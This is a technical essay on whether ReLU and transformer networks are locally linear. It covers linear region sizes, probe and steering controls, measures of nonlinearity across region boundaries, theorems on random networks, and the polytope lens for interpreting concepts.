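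The length of a steering vector is easy to get wrong. Yao and colleagues point out that some steering methods normalise the vector before multiplying it by a coefficient and others don't, so the same coefficient can produce very different displacements. In work on why chat models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues added an estimated vector to the activations and also removed the activations' component along that vector. Adding a vector gives the same δ for every input, while removing a component gives a δ equal to the size of that component, which varies between inputs.

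Shuffled labels can serve as two controls. Fitting a probe to shuffled labels on an unchanged network shows how well the probe can fit noise. Training the whole network on shuffled labels shows whether its regions are related to the concept.

Comparing with a random network is as important for probes as for regions. A wide layer with random weights preserves much of the information in the input, so if a concept is easy to read from the pixels, a probe on that layer may do well even though the network has learned nothing.

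### A worked case

Hanin and Rolnick computed every region in a square that passes through an MNIST 0, 1 and 2, for a network with three layers of 64 neurons. Suppose someone claims that the third layer of such a network encodes a digit's identity locally linearly. The claim is about the map from the pixels to a probe on the third layer, so all 192 neurons can contribute region boundaries.

Two MNIST images are typically about 10 apart when pixels run from 0 to 1, so δ is about 10 for a change from one digit to another. We can roughly estimate ℓ before training, when biases are close to zero. A first-layer neuron then has opposite signs for two images with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the images. For MNIST images, θ is typically about 66°, so about 24 of the 64 first-layer neurons switch between two images. The angle shrinks to about 57° after the first layer and 50° after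 the second, so about 20 more neurons switch in the second layer and 18 in the third.

The line from one digit to the other therefore crosses on average at least 62 boundaries and so passes through at least 63 regions. The pieces are about 0.16 long and ρ is about 0.016, so the exact map around the first image holds for less than 2% of the distance to the second.

Training probably doesn't change the length of regions along a line much. Hanin and Rolnick found that the number of regions along lines through MNIST images stayed within a small factor of its initial value during training, even when they randomised some of the labels. Region length therefore hardly distinguishes a network that has learned digits from one that has memorised random labels.

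The claim fails every test. The region ends long before the digit changes, it probably contains no second image, and a random network would give about the same result. The third layer may still encode digits along fixed directions, but local linearity is not evidence that it does.

A penalty on small regions improves the ratio but does not bring it to 1. In the most strongly penalised MNIST network, the median distance to the nearest boundary was about 0.03. If the first boundary in a typical direction is about 70 times further away, as estimated for random networks, ℓ is about 2 and ρ about 0.2. The guarantee would cover about a fifth of the change from one digit to another. Most test images were also still the only one in their region, which leaves few pairs within a region on which to test a direction.

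Other results would support stronger conclusions:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| ρ is far below 1, with about one data point per region | Nothing about the concept |
| ρ is at least 1, but a random network gives the same value | A fact about the architecture or the scale of the biases |
| ρ is at least 1 only after training on the correct labels | Training has made the response to this change exactly affine for these inputs |
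| Regions contain many more than 2(d + 1) points, and a rule beats shuffled labels on held-out points | The concept has a direction inside those regions |
| Directions in different regions agree more closely than in the controls | Evidence for a shared direction, whatever the value of ρ |

### Smooth networks

A local linearity claim can be just as uninformative for networks with smooth activation functions, even though they have no exact affine pieces, because any differentiable map is nearly linear close enough to a given point. If the map's second derivative along a line never exceeds M in magnitude, the linear approximation is off by at most Mt²/2 after a step of length t. The error therefore stays within a tolerance ε for any step no longer than √(2ε/M).

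Calling a function "locally linear" is informative only if the claim comes with a radius and an error. For example, sin(x) is guaranteed to stay within 0.01 of its tangent over a radius of 0.14. The function sin(1000x) is also locally linear, but the guaranteed radius for the same error is 0.00014.

*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of concepts and meaning that relies on this property. It treats maps between "cognitive spaces" as linear, even for desires and emotional appraisals, on the grounds that the Jacobian approximates any smooth map near the current point. That argument would justify a linear model of any smooth process, so it gives no reason to expect linearity over the distance between two actual desires. The paper also cites evidence that linear maps capture relations between word meanings, which is a better argument but applies only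 to words.

Fitting many small linear pieces has the same weakness. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how they represent concepts such as temperature and the days of the week, whose activations in a language model lie along curves or curved surfaces. An autoencoder can use one small set of directions for the whole curve or surface, or cover it with many features that are each active on a small patch.

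Adding more linear patches can always reduce the error. If seven straight chords replace a circle of radius 1, the largest error is about 0.1, and with 70 chords it is about 0.001. Enough chords can approximate the circle to any accuracy, although no single direction describes it. Bhalla and colleagues therefore warn that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still break a concept into fragments.

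Zhu and colleagues made a checkable local claim. In their small MNIST networks, they counted the data points for which a ball of fixed radius around the point lies in a single region. They specified the radius, and the error is zero because the network is exactly affine within each such ball. They also made the same count for random images, so a reader can see whether the result is specific to real data.

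*On polytopes*, a forum post, argues that we should expect more ReLU regions where a network's function curves more. But a boundary where the slope hardly changes counts as much as a sharp kink, so a small ρ doesn't rule out approximate linearity over a longer distance.

### What the claim has to specify

In their survey of the LRH, Lee and colleagues ask for similar precision about claims that don't involve regions. Their proposed definition requires a measure of error and a tolerance, as well as the model, layer, feature and dataset. The layer represents the feature linearly if the average error of some affine readout on the dataset is within the tolerance. For a classifier, a tolerance of 0.05 means an accuracy of at least 95%.

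The definition separates forming a representation from using it. A successful probe shows that a feature is linearly readable at a layer. To show that the model uses the representation, a researcher has to change it and observe the corresponding change in the model's output. This distinction is useful because papers often cite probe results to justify steering.

But the definition has no baseline. If the inputs are d + 1 points whose activations are in general position, every yes-or-no feature meets it with a tolerance of zero, even one whose values were set by coin tosses. A random network could also meet it for a concept that is easy to read from the input. Naming the model, layer, feature and dataset makes a claim testable, but a positive result is informative only with controls for both cases.

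Yao and colleagues also want researchers to state which changes of coordinates they regard as mere changes of description. At a minimum, these include any change the architecture allows that leaves the network's function intact, and a claim about the model has to hold after such a change. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger, but the network still computes the same function.

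This rules out some ways of measuring regions. In the three-neuron network, take the first-layer activations (1, 1), for which the second layer's pre-activation is c = h₁ + h₂ − 1. The nearest boundary in activation space is 0.707 away. If we rescale the first neuron by 10, the activations become (10, 1), c becomes h₁/10 + h₂ − 1, and the distance becomes 0.995. The ratio ρ doesn't change. A steering vector of (−2, 0) reaches the boundary halfway along, and so does its equivalent after the rescaling, (−20, 0). Regions in input space also stay the same, because the rescaling doesn't turn any neuron on or off.

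Yao and colleagues set their minimum for these symmetries, not for the linearity inside regions, but the same reasoning applies to both. A claim about what a model has learned should go beyond what its architecture guarantees. They add that "admissibility alone carries no content", because a researcher can always weaken a claim until it satisfies their conditions. Shrinking a neighbourhood until the network is linear inside it weakens a local linearity claim in the same way.

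Yao and colleagues accept the objection that the geometry of the trained weights is a fact about the model people use. They reply that this fact belongs to one training run, and that anyone who wants to generalise has to show that it holds across other runs. For region sizes, this means repeating the measurement with several random seeds.

### Findings that are not trivial

A large region can be a real finding. In one traffic-sign network, training with Croce and colleagues' penalty moved the region boundaries beyond the decision boundary for nearly every test image, so ρ was above 1 for the smallest change that altered the classifier's answer. Ordinary training of the same architecture rarely did this, so the architecture can't explain the result. But the smallest such change may not make the image look anything like a different traffic sign, so ρ could be much lower for a change that a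 driver would recognise.

The LRH is closer to a claim that many regions share a direction, which can be true even when the regions are small. In the credit network, for example, nearly all regions contain a single training point, yet many of the ten local maps with the most points had similar coefficients and worked well on the whole training set. When Sudjianto and colleagues merged similar regions, a single logistic regression was enough. Sattelberg and colleagues also grouped a network's linear regions into clusters while preserving its accuracy.

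The credit result still needs the random-network control. A single logistic regression works on the raw inputs, so the shared direction was already in the data, and a probe on an untrained network might have found it too.

Sonthalia and colleagues provide evidence of this kind for image models. Their definition of local linearity depends on how a researcher divides the images into groups. If each group contained only one pair of images, every model would be locally linear, because there would be no other pair in the group to compare it with. Their groups are much larger, but 99.1% of the tests within one kind of image were still positive, so the result hardly distinguishes one model from another.

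The tests between kinds of picture are more informative, since only 52.2% were positive. For the change from two to three, a vision transformer trained on labelled images failed 8 of 12 comparisons, while a CLIP model, trained to match images with captions, passed all 12. In models where directions agreed better between kinds of picture, a direction found in one kind was also better at classifying images of another. All 46 models were trained, so it is unclear how an untrained one would score. Even with random weights, two groups of images with different average activations might pass the test within one kind of picture.

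The triviality argument doesn't apply to claims about a probe at a single layer, because those claims don't involve regions. A probe can still succeed for uninteresting reasons, so it needs its own controls. Lee and colleagues cite a test by Guo and colleagues, who found that embeddings lined up better with attributes such as age and occupation than they did when the pairs were randomly reshuffled.

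Lee and colleagues caution that rejecting one null hypothesis, such as random pairing, shows only that the activations have more linear structure than that null would produce, not that the space is organised linearly.

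## Testing whether linearity continues across region boundaries

A network can stay close to affine well past the edge of a region. It is guaranteed to be exactly affine only up to the first boundary, but the change there depends on which neuron switches, and one neuron among thousands usually has very little effect. Tiny regions alone therefore don't show that a network is strongly nonlinear.

### How much changes at one boundary

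When a single neuron switches on or off, the output's gradient changes by the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that neuron. In the three-neuron example, the line from (2, 1) to (2, 2.5) crosses one boundary, at (2, 2), where a₁ switches off. The gradient of a₁ is (1, −1) and the output's sensitivity to it is 1, so the output's gradient goes from (2, 0) to (2, 0) − (1, −1) = (1, 1).

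That is a large change, but the network has only three neurons. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a random network with one hidden layer of any width k:

f(x) = (1/√k) × [±ReLU(w₁·x) ± … ± ReLU(w_k·x)],

where the signs are random and each weight vector has a length of about 1. About half the neurons are on for any input, which gives the gradient a length of about 0.7. One neuron contributes a vector of length 1/√k. With 10,000 neurons this is 0.01, so crossing one boundary changes the gradient by about 1.4%.

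The signs are random, so the changes that successive switches make to the gradient partly cancel. If a share p of the neurons switch between two inputs, the cosine between the two gradients is about 1 − p. After an input crosses 1,000 boundaries in the 10,000-neuron network, the gradient still has a cosine of about 0.9 with the gradient at the start.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) similarly break down the difference between the gradients at two inputs for deeper networks, writing it as a sum with one term per layer. Each layer's term includes only those of its neurons that are on for one input and off for the other.

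In a trained network the weights are no longer independent, so the contributions could add up instead of cancelling. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST and found that a region's gradient was still closely related to those of the surrounding regions. Batch normalisation weakened the relation slightly. It also gave the narrowest regions, but all the networks they compared had test accuracies between 97.5% and 98.3%, so region size can change a good deal with little change in accuracy.

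Small regions can be a sign that a network has learned a smooth function accurately. *Theoretical Analysis of the Advantage of Deepening Neural Networks* (Esaki, Nakahara and Matsushima, 2020) points out that a piecewise linear network can follow a smooth curve closely only if its largest region is small. For example, if a network approximates x² between 0 and 1 with ten straight pieces of equal width that join points on the curve, its largest error is 0.0025 and its slope jumps by 0.2 from one piece to the next. A network that approximates the same curve with 100 such pieces has ten times as many regions, but its largest error is 0.000025 and each jump is 0.02.

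### Three measures

To test linearity beyond one region, choose a starting input x, a change u and a single number f that the network computes, such as one output or the reading of a probe. Three measures then apply:

1. The first-order error is the gap between the true value and the prediction of the affine map at x: |f(x + u) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·u|.
2. The gradient cosine compares the directions of the gradients at the two ends: ∇f(x)·∇f(x + u) / (‖∇f(x)‖ ‖∇f(x + u)‖).
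3. The absolute deviation is the area between the output along the segment and the straight line joining its values at the two ends: ‖u‖ × ∫ |f(x + tu) − (1 − t)f(x) − t·f(x + u)| dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

Gamba and colleagues introduced the last of these to check whether counting regions is a good way to measure nonlinearity.

In the example, x is (2, 1) and u is (0, 1.5). The map at the starting point, 2x₁ − 3, predicts an output of 1, and the network outputs 1.5, so the first-order error is 0.5. The gradients at the two ends of the path are (2, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 2 / (2 × 1.414) = 0.707. The output stays at 1 for the first unit of the path and then rises to 1.5, while the straight line between the endpoints rises over all 1.5 units. The gap between them is widest at the boundary, where it is 1/3. The absolute deviation is the area of a triangle with base 1.5 and height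 1/3, which is 0.25.

The cosine and the first-order error give different impressions because they measure different things. A cosine of 0.707 suggests moderate agreement, but the local map predicted no change in the output, so the first-order error equals the whole change. The cosine compares the gradients across every direction of input space, including directions in which the input didn't move. It also ignores length, so gradients of (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 1. If the gradient is zero at either end, the cosine is undefined.

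Bartlett and colleagues use the fact that the first-order error is never more than the length of u times the largest change in the gradient within that distance of x. This bound can be very loose. In the example, the ball of radius 1.5 around (2, 1) includes inputs where the gradient is zero, so the largest change is 2 and the bound is 3, six times the actual error. The bound is still useful for proofs because it turns a claim about gradients into a claim about outputs.

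Absolute deviation also accounts for the size and position of each kink, which a count of regions ignores. On a path of length L, a single kink that changes the slope by Δ at a distance s from the start gives an absolute deviation of |Δ|·s·(L − s)/2, which in the example is 1 × 1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. A region count gives a hundred kinks of size 0.001 a hundred times the weight of one kink of size 0.1. But together the small kinks can't contribute more absolute deviation than the large one would in the middle of the path, and they contribute less if some bend the other way.

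Absolute deviation depends on the scale of the output. Doubling the last layer's weights and bias doubles the deviation without making the function any less straight. Dividing the deviation by the path length times the change in output makes it easier to compare networks. In the example, the resulting score is 0.25 / (1.5 × 0.5) = 0.33. If the output only rises or only falls along the path, the score can't exceed 0.5, and it approaches 0.5 when the whole change happens at one end.

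### Region counts against absolute deviation

Gamba and colleagues compared the two measures on VGG8 and ResNet18, networks much larger than those in the earlier counting studies. VGG8 is a convolutional network with eight layers and about 174,000 weights and biases. Their version of ResNet18 has 18 layers, skip connections, and about 700,000 weights and biases. They trained both networks on CIFAR-10 and also trained VGG8 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes.

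Gamba and colleagues measured along 1,024 closed paths. Each path starts at a training image, passes through copies of it shifted by four pixels in different directions, and returns to the start. Straight lines connect neighbouring images, of which each path has eight. The corners are therefore realistic images, but the points between them are blends of two shifted copies. The procedure gives one absolute deviation per class output, and they combined these into one score by treating them as a vector and taking its length.

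A comparison of computing times in the paper implies that each path crosses about 78,000 regions on average for VGG8 and about four times as many for ResNet18. Given the layer sizes, each neuron switches on or off two or three times on average along a path.

If more regions meant more nonlinearity, paths that cross more regions would tend to have larger absolute deviations. Gamba and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the paths in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across all networks and training conditions, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.27. The lowest was for VGG8 trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and no data augmentation, and the highest was for ResNet18 trained on entirely random labels.

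They also compared the same path in two networks, one of which had presumably learned a more nonlinear function. Training without augmentation (adding shifted and flipped copies of the images) should give a less smooth function than training with it. Fitting random labels should require a more nonlinear function than fitting correct ones. The table gives the share of paths on which each measure was higher for the presumably more nonlinear network.

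| Comparison | Network and data | Absolute deviation higher | Region density higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation, against with | VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 66% |
| Without augmentation, against with | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 3% |
| Without augmentation, against with | VGG8, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 38% |
| 20% random labels, against none | VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20% random labels, against none | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 95% |
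| All labels random, against none | VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% |
| All labels random, against none | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |

Absolute deviation gave the expected answer almost every time. Region density did so for ResNet18 with random labels, but for VGG8 it gave the opposite answer on practically every path. (The caption of one of the paper's figures swaps the two networks.) Region counts alone would suggest that VGG8 became more linear as it memorised random labels.

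The absolute deviations are not normalised, so some of the difference could come from larger outputs. Gamba and colleagues trained the random-label networks to 100% training accuracy but the correct-label ones only until the loss fell below a set value, and longer training often makes outputs larger. This weakens the evidence that absolute deviation measures nonlinearity correctly. It doesn't affect the finding that region density is inconsistent, because rescaling the output doesn't move the region boundaries.

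The last experiment varied the width of ResNet18 from 1 to 64 channels in its first stage, with 20% random labels. Test error fell at first, then rose to a peak at a width of 16, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, where the network became just large enough to fit every training label. Absolute deviation followed the same course, while region density increased with width throughout. Past the threshold, wider networks therefore had more regions along the same paths but were closer to linear along them.

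This experiment is the most direct evidence that trained networks can have small regions and still be approximately linear. It used one architecture, one dataset and three random seeds, and its paths were shifts of the image by a few pixels. A shift doesn't change the object in the picture, so the experiment doesn't show that a change from cat to dog would be equally smooth.

### Later evidence

A follow-up, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), instead measures how sharply the loss changes with the input around each training image, and how this sharpness varies as the number of parameters grows. This is useful for studying how networks fit noisy labels, but it is less informative about linearity. The loss can be flat around an image because the network is very confident there, even if its outputs vary in a complicated way.

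A more recent engineering result tests the redundancy of regions by removing some of them. Chemical engineers use small ReLU networks as stand-ins for expensive process simulations and then search for the best operating conditions, a search that slows down as the number of regions grows. The method of Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, works on a network that has already been trained:

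1. It shifts the biases of neurons that are almost always off until they are always off, and then deletes them.
2. It merges neurons whose on/off patterns are highly correlated.
3. It shifts the biases of neurons that are almost always on until they never switch.

The method also corrects for the error these changes introduce. In a design problem that combined three such networks, the search took 40 to 50% less time, and its solutions stayed within 1% of the reference. If removing boundaries barely changes the answer, those boundaries added little nonlinearity that mattered to the problem. But these networks have few inputs and smooth targets, so the result may not hold for image or language models.

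### Theorems on random networks

Bubeck and colleagues proved that a network with random weights behaves almost linearly over distances that are long compared with its regions. They used this result to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change the network's answer.

Their argument distinguishes three scales around an input x with d coordinates and length √d:

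- At the microscopic scale, steps are much shorter than 1. Here the kinks of ReLU matter, and the proof has to limit how many neurons can switch at once.
- At the mesoscopic scale, steps may be longer but are still much shorter than √d. Here the gradient changes by only a small fraction of its own length.
- At the macroscopic scale, steps are comparable to √d, the length of the input itself. The theorem makes no claim here, and the function may be very complicated.

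The output at x and its gradient are both usually around 1 in size, so one step of length around 1 along the gradient is enough to flip the sign of an almost linear function. That step is about 1/√d times as long as the input, or 3.6% of its length for an MNIST-sized input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that such small sign-flipping steps also exist for other activation functions, in the limit of infinite width and input dimension.

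The mesoscopic scale is far larger than a region. In the random network with 784 inputs and 10,000 neurons, x has length 28, and the nearest boundary is typically about 0.0001 away. A step of 2.8 at right angles to x turns it by 5.7°. This switches about 3.2% of the neurons on or off, so the step crosses more than 300 boundaries, but the cosine between the gradients at its two ends is still about 0.97.

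Bartlett and colleagues extend the proof to several layers. At each layer, the narrowest layer so far limits how many directions the image of a ball around the input can vary in. This limits how many different activation patterns the proof has to rule out. They show that the change in the gradient throughout the ball goes to zero as the layers get wider, while the gradient itself does not shrink to zero.

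Both theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The weights are random and independent, and there are no biases.
- For ReLU, the theorem for one hidden layer needs more neurons than inputs, by a factor that grows with the number of inputs, but fewer than exponentially many.
- The theorem for several layers needs a fixed depth, and no layer can be too narrow compared with the widest.

The guarantees also place no useful limit on networks of ordinary size. For 784 inputs, 10,000 neurons and steps of length up to 1, the formula of Bubeck and colleagues bounds the change in the gradient by about 137, but the gradient's length is about 0.7. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the width of the narrowest layer to be at least a quantity raised to an exponent of 240 times the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers and a widest layer of 1,000 neurons, the narrowest layer would need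 more than 10⁵⁴⁰ neurons, even with an unspecified constant in the formula set to 1.

Experiments suggest that the effect appears at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one to six hidden layers, searching for steps along the gradient that flip the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, they found such a step for every sampled input once the input dimension and the number of neurons both exceeded 50. Deeper networks needed larger sizes. But a sign flip is weaker evidence of linearity than a small first-order error, because a function that curves substantially can still cross zero along its gradient.

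Trained networks don't meet the assumptions, because training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks keep this near-linearity after training. Gamba and colleagues found higher absolute deviation after training than before on essentially every path. That comparison is hard to interpret because they initialized some of the ResNet18's layers almost at zero, so its outputs probably hardly varied before training.

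The evidence that near-linearity can fail in trained networks is clearer. Bubeck and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained networks to resist adversarial examples found by a single gradient step. The networks resisted those examples fairly well, but attacks that took several steps and recomputed the gradient each time still succeeded. If the gradient at the input had stayed accurate over the whole distance, one step should have worked about as well as several.

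### Width, depth and distance

Making a network wider shrinks its linear regions but leaves the function about as curved as before, so width alone does not make a network almost linear in its input. This follows from the cosine of 1 − p, because for a random layer the share of neurons that switch depends on the angle between the two inputs and not on the number of neurons. A layer that is a hundred times wider has a hundred times as many boundaries between the two inputs, but each has a hundredth of the effect on the cosine.

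Neural tangent kernel theory describes very wide networks as nearly linear in their weights. During training, the output for a fixed input changes almost linearly as the weights change, but the same network can be strongly curved as a function of its input. According to Bubeck and colleagues, even the adversarial result is an open problem at exponential width.

Depth reduces agreement between gradients. In a random network with several wide layers, the average cosine between them is roughly the product of the shares of neurons that keep their state in each layer. The network in the worked case on digits has three layers of 64 neurons, and about 24, 20 and 18 neurons in those layers switch between two typical MNIST images. The estimated cosine is therefore 40/64 × 44/64 × 46/64, or about 0.31. This is well above the cosine between unrelated directions in 784 dimensions, which is usually within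 a few hundredths of zero, but far too low for one affine map to describe both images.

The same calculation gives a cosine of 0.91 for a change that is a tenth as long as the image, at right angles to it, and crosses about six boundaries. So before training, this network is roughly linear over a small change but clearly nonlinear from one digit to another. Two digits are about as far apart as a digit is from the all-zero image, so the change between them is macroscopic, a scale the theorems don't cover.

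Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random network usually gives almost the same output for all input vectors of the same length if its depth is at least the cube of the input dimension and its layers are wide enough. Such a network would have a small first-order error for any input change that preserves length, because the output barely changes. Tests that report a small error should therefore always report the size of the change in the output as well.

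Approximate linearity across many regions can thus fail, as it does between digits in the random network above and in networks trained against one-step attacks. This makes it more informative than exact linearity within one region, which holds in every ReLU network. Testing it still requires the same controls, because a random network already has a cosine of 0.91 over the smaller change. If a trained network also scored 0.91 there, we would not need concepts to explain its near-linearity.

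### When an average hides the concept

A good average score doesn't establish that linearity continues across region boundaries for any particular concept. Gamba and colleagues' combined score, for example, can barely change when the deviation of one output changes a lot. Suppose a network has 100 outputs, of which 99 have an absolute deviation of 1 and the output of interest has 0.1. The combined score is 9.950. If the deviation of the output of interest rises tenfold to 1, the score rises to 10, an increase of half a percent.

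The problem is worse for probes, because a probe can read a small part of a layer. In the random network with 10,000 neurons, the output is nearly linear because it sums thousands of small kinks with random signs. Along the same path, the gradient of a probe that reads a single neuron can drop from full length to zero at its only kink. The theorems don't cover such probes, because they assume random output weights, whereas a researcher chooses a probe's weights to fit a concept.

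The objection holds for combined scores, but all three measures work for a single number. For a probe, f can be its output, w·h + b, and u can be the difference between two inputs that differ in the concept. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per input, and computing the first-order error takes one more evaluation of the network. For steering, x is the layer's activation vector, u is the vector added, and f is the output that the vector is meant to change.

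Averages over inputs can also hide failures. Gamba and colleagues summarise many of their results by the median path, which would not change if the most nonlinear tenth of the paths became far more nonlinear. For a concept, a more useful measure is the share of pairs whose first-order error exceeds a stated fraction of the true change. In the three-neuron example, the error is 100% of the true change, because the local map predicted no change and the output rose by 0.5.

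## Comparing regions and directions as carriers of concepts in image and language models

The first-order error and the other measures of approximate linearity apply to any differentiable network. Activation regions exist only in piecewise linear networks, and most large language models are not piecewise linear. Even so, several research groups have used regions, or something like them, to explain how such models store concepts. Others look for concepts in directions or in the local map itself.

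### What is left of regions in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps an activation vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Each sublayer reads this vector and adds its output to it. A normalisation step rescales the vector before a sublayer reads it. Attention sublayers move information between tokens, while feed-forward sublayers process each token's vector separately.

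Four common components are not piecewise linear:

- GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, multiplies the pre-activation z by a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope goes gradually from −0.13 at z = −1.4 to 1.13 at z = 1.4, whereas the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1.
- Gated units such as SwiGLU, which Llama 3 uses, multiply two functions of the input together.
- Softmax attention takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights that depend on exponentials of products of activations.
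- Layer normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size.

A feed-forward sublayer with ReLU still has exact regions in the space of its own inputs, but the transformer as a whole does not. A GELU neuron is nearly on or off once its input z is more than about 3 from zero, where the slope is within about 0.01 of 1 or 0, so we can treat the regions as having blurred edges. Earlier work on spline theory describes such regions by replacing each 1 or 0 in the activation pattern with a probability and averaging the affine maps using those probabilities.

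Gated units differ from ReLUs even more. When a SwiGLU gate is wide open, the unit's output is roughly the product of two linear functions of the input. If a step raises both from 10 to 12, the output rises from about 100 to about 144, while the affine map at the starting point predicts about 140. The Jacobian has changed even though no gate changed sign. The model is therefore not affine within a region where the pattern of open and closed gates is fixed, and it is more useful to measure how quickly the Jacobian changes along a path.

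### A linear map that is exact at one point

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) reproduces a language model's output with a linear system. He runs the model on one piece of text and freezes three things at their current values: the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the Swish half of each gated unit. The remaining operations are linear, so the output vector is the sum of the tokens' input vectors, each multiplied by its own matrix. For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, the relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in single precision.

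This is much weaker than linearity inside a region. Golden states that the reconstruction holds only at the exact input, not in its neighbourhood. For example, if every coordinate of the input to the normalisation step grows by 10%, so does the divisor, and the output stays the same, whereas the frozen map would give an output 10% larger. A ReLU network without biases also equals its Jacobian times the input, but its Jacobian is the same throughout a region.

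A matrix can also match any function exactly at a single nonzero input. If the function maps x to y, so does the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖², however the function computes y. The small error therefore confirms that Golden implemented the freezing correctly, but it provides little evidence about concepts. The content of his matrices could be more informative. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions dominate each matrix, and they correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and to words about bridges. A comparison with nearby inputs would show whether these directions are tied to the topic or only to that one sentence.

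### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case for treating activation regions, which it calls polytopes, as units of meaning. It starts from the observation that neurons and directions often respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't at right angles, but the features then interfere with each other. ReLU can suppress this interference if it stays below a neuron's threshold, and a description that uses only directions leaves out these thresholds.

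Regions can be defined in a hidden layer's activation space by the on/off pattern of that layer and the ones after it, called a spline code. Two neighbouring regions differ in one digit of the code, so their affine maps are usually similar. The proposed unit of meaning is therefore a group of nearby regions, which avoids the problem that a single region rarely contains more than one data point.

Black and colleagues looked for such groups in InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small by clustering activation vectors. In other runs, they clustered spline codes by the number of digits in which two codes differ. Most clusters seemed to have a single meaning, such as one kind of animal, DNA strings, decimal points in numbers, or references to tables and figures. The researchers judged this by looking at examples rather than with a score. GPT2-small uses GELU, so its codes record the signs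 of pre-activations and don't identify exact regions.

The clusters aren't evidence for regions over directions as carriers of concepts. Nearby activation vectors should have similar meanings if either view is right, and the clusters of raw activations, which don't use region boundaries, looked just as meaningful. Black and colleagues also extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT2-small and found that these, too, largely had single meanings. They conclude that some directions keep their meaning across all of a layer's regions.

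Their second test asked whether boundaries are denser between classes than within them. For each pair of images, they divided the number of digits that differ between the two codes by the straight-line distance between the two activation vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, this density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The untrained network showed no such difference. They describe the difference in the trained network as small, and it was larger in layers closer to the output.

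Geometry alone could produce some of this difference. In a random ReLU layer without biases, the number of neurons that switch between two vectors is proportional to the angle between them, while the straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle. For vectors of equal length, the measured density is therefore about 6% higher at 90° than at 60°. If training increases the angle between classes, pairs from different classes will have a higher measured density even where boundaries are no denser. This effect would also be missing from an untrained network, where class has little influence on the angle.

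A more direct measurement gives weaker support. Black and colleagues followed curved paths between activation vectors of different classes and counted regions around 150 random points at each position. In an early layer, region density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed often, but they call this trend relatively weak. In later layers, density fell along the path and varied less.

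The last test varied the length of the activation vector. If a direction carries a concept, a longer vector should only strengthen the concept, but when the team scaled up the activations for a cougar, the network's classification changed to cheetah. The team had predicted that such changes would happen where boundaries between linear regions are dense, but density peaked about halfway between the activation vector and the origin, even in random directions, and declined as the vector grew. The classification still changed at large scales, where there were few boundaries.

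That failure occurs because a classifier's answer can change inside a single region, as in the three-neuron example. Black and colleagues conclude that boundaries mark only the lower limit of the scales at which a direction keeps its meaning. They also acknowledge that their approach replaces directions that are valid everywhere with directions that are valid locally, and that it doesn't yet offer a way to break a representation into separate features.

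### Objections from the forum discussion

When the work appeared on the Alignment Forum, a commenter objected that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights. This is the triviality argument again. Of the three experiments, only the density test comes close to a quantitative answer.

The same commenter said that the directional view never assumed a linear network. On that view, researchers read directions after a nonlinearity, and the nonlinear step between two layers turns old meaningful directions into new ones. That seems right, and it fits the earlier distinction between a probe on one layer and a map between layers. A purely linear step could only recombine the directions it receives. Computing features requires the nonlinearity, but that does not imply that regions represent them.

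The third objection was specific to transformers. Layer normalisation rescales the vector each time it enters a sublayer, by a factor that depends on every feature present. Rescaling preserves the vector's direction but could move it into another region, so a meaning tied to one region may be lost. Training should therefore favour encoding meaning in directions.

Lee Sharkey agreed that this was reasonable, but noted that directions and regions can coincide. If every boundary passes through the origin, as in a ReLU sublayer without biases, each region is an unbounded cone and acts like a range of directions. He added that each layer remains nonlinear even if normalisation favours directions, so an explanation still has to account for the nonlinearity somewhere.

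Normalisation produces cone-shaped regions even when the neurons have biases, if we consider only the next sublayer. That sublayer receives the direction of the residual-stream vector but not its length, so stretching the whole vector can't switch a neuron on or off. Adding another feature can. Suppose a feature of strength 3 is the only one present, so its strength is 1 after the vector is scaled to length 1. If a second feature of strength 4 is added at right angles, the total length becomes 5 and the first feature's scaled strength falls to 0.6. A neuron that is active only when this scaled strength is at least 0.8 then switches off, even though the first feature's original strength and direction haven't changed, which supports the objection.

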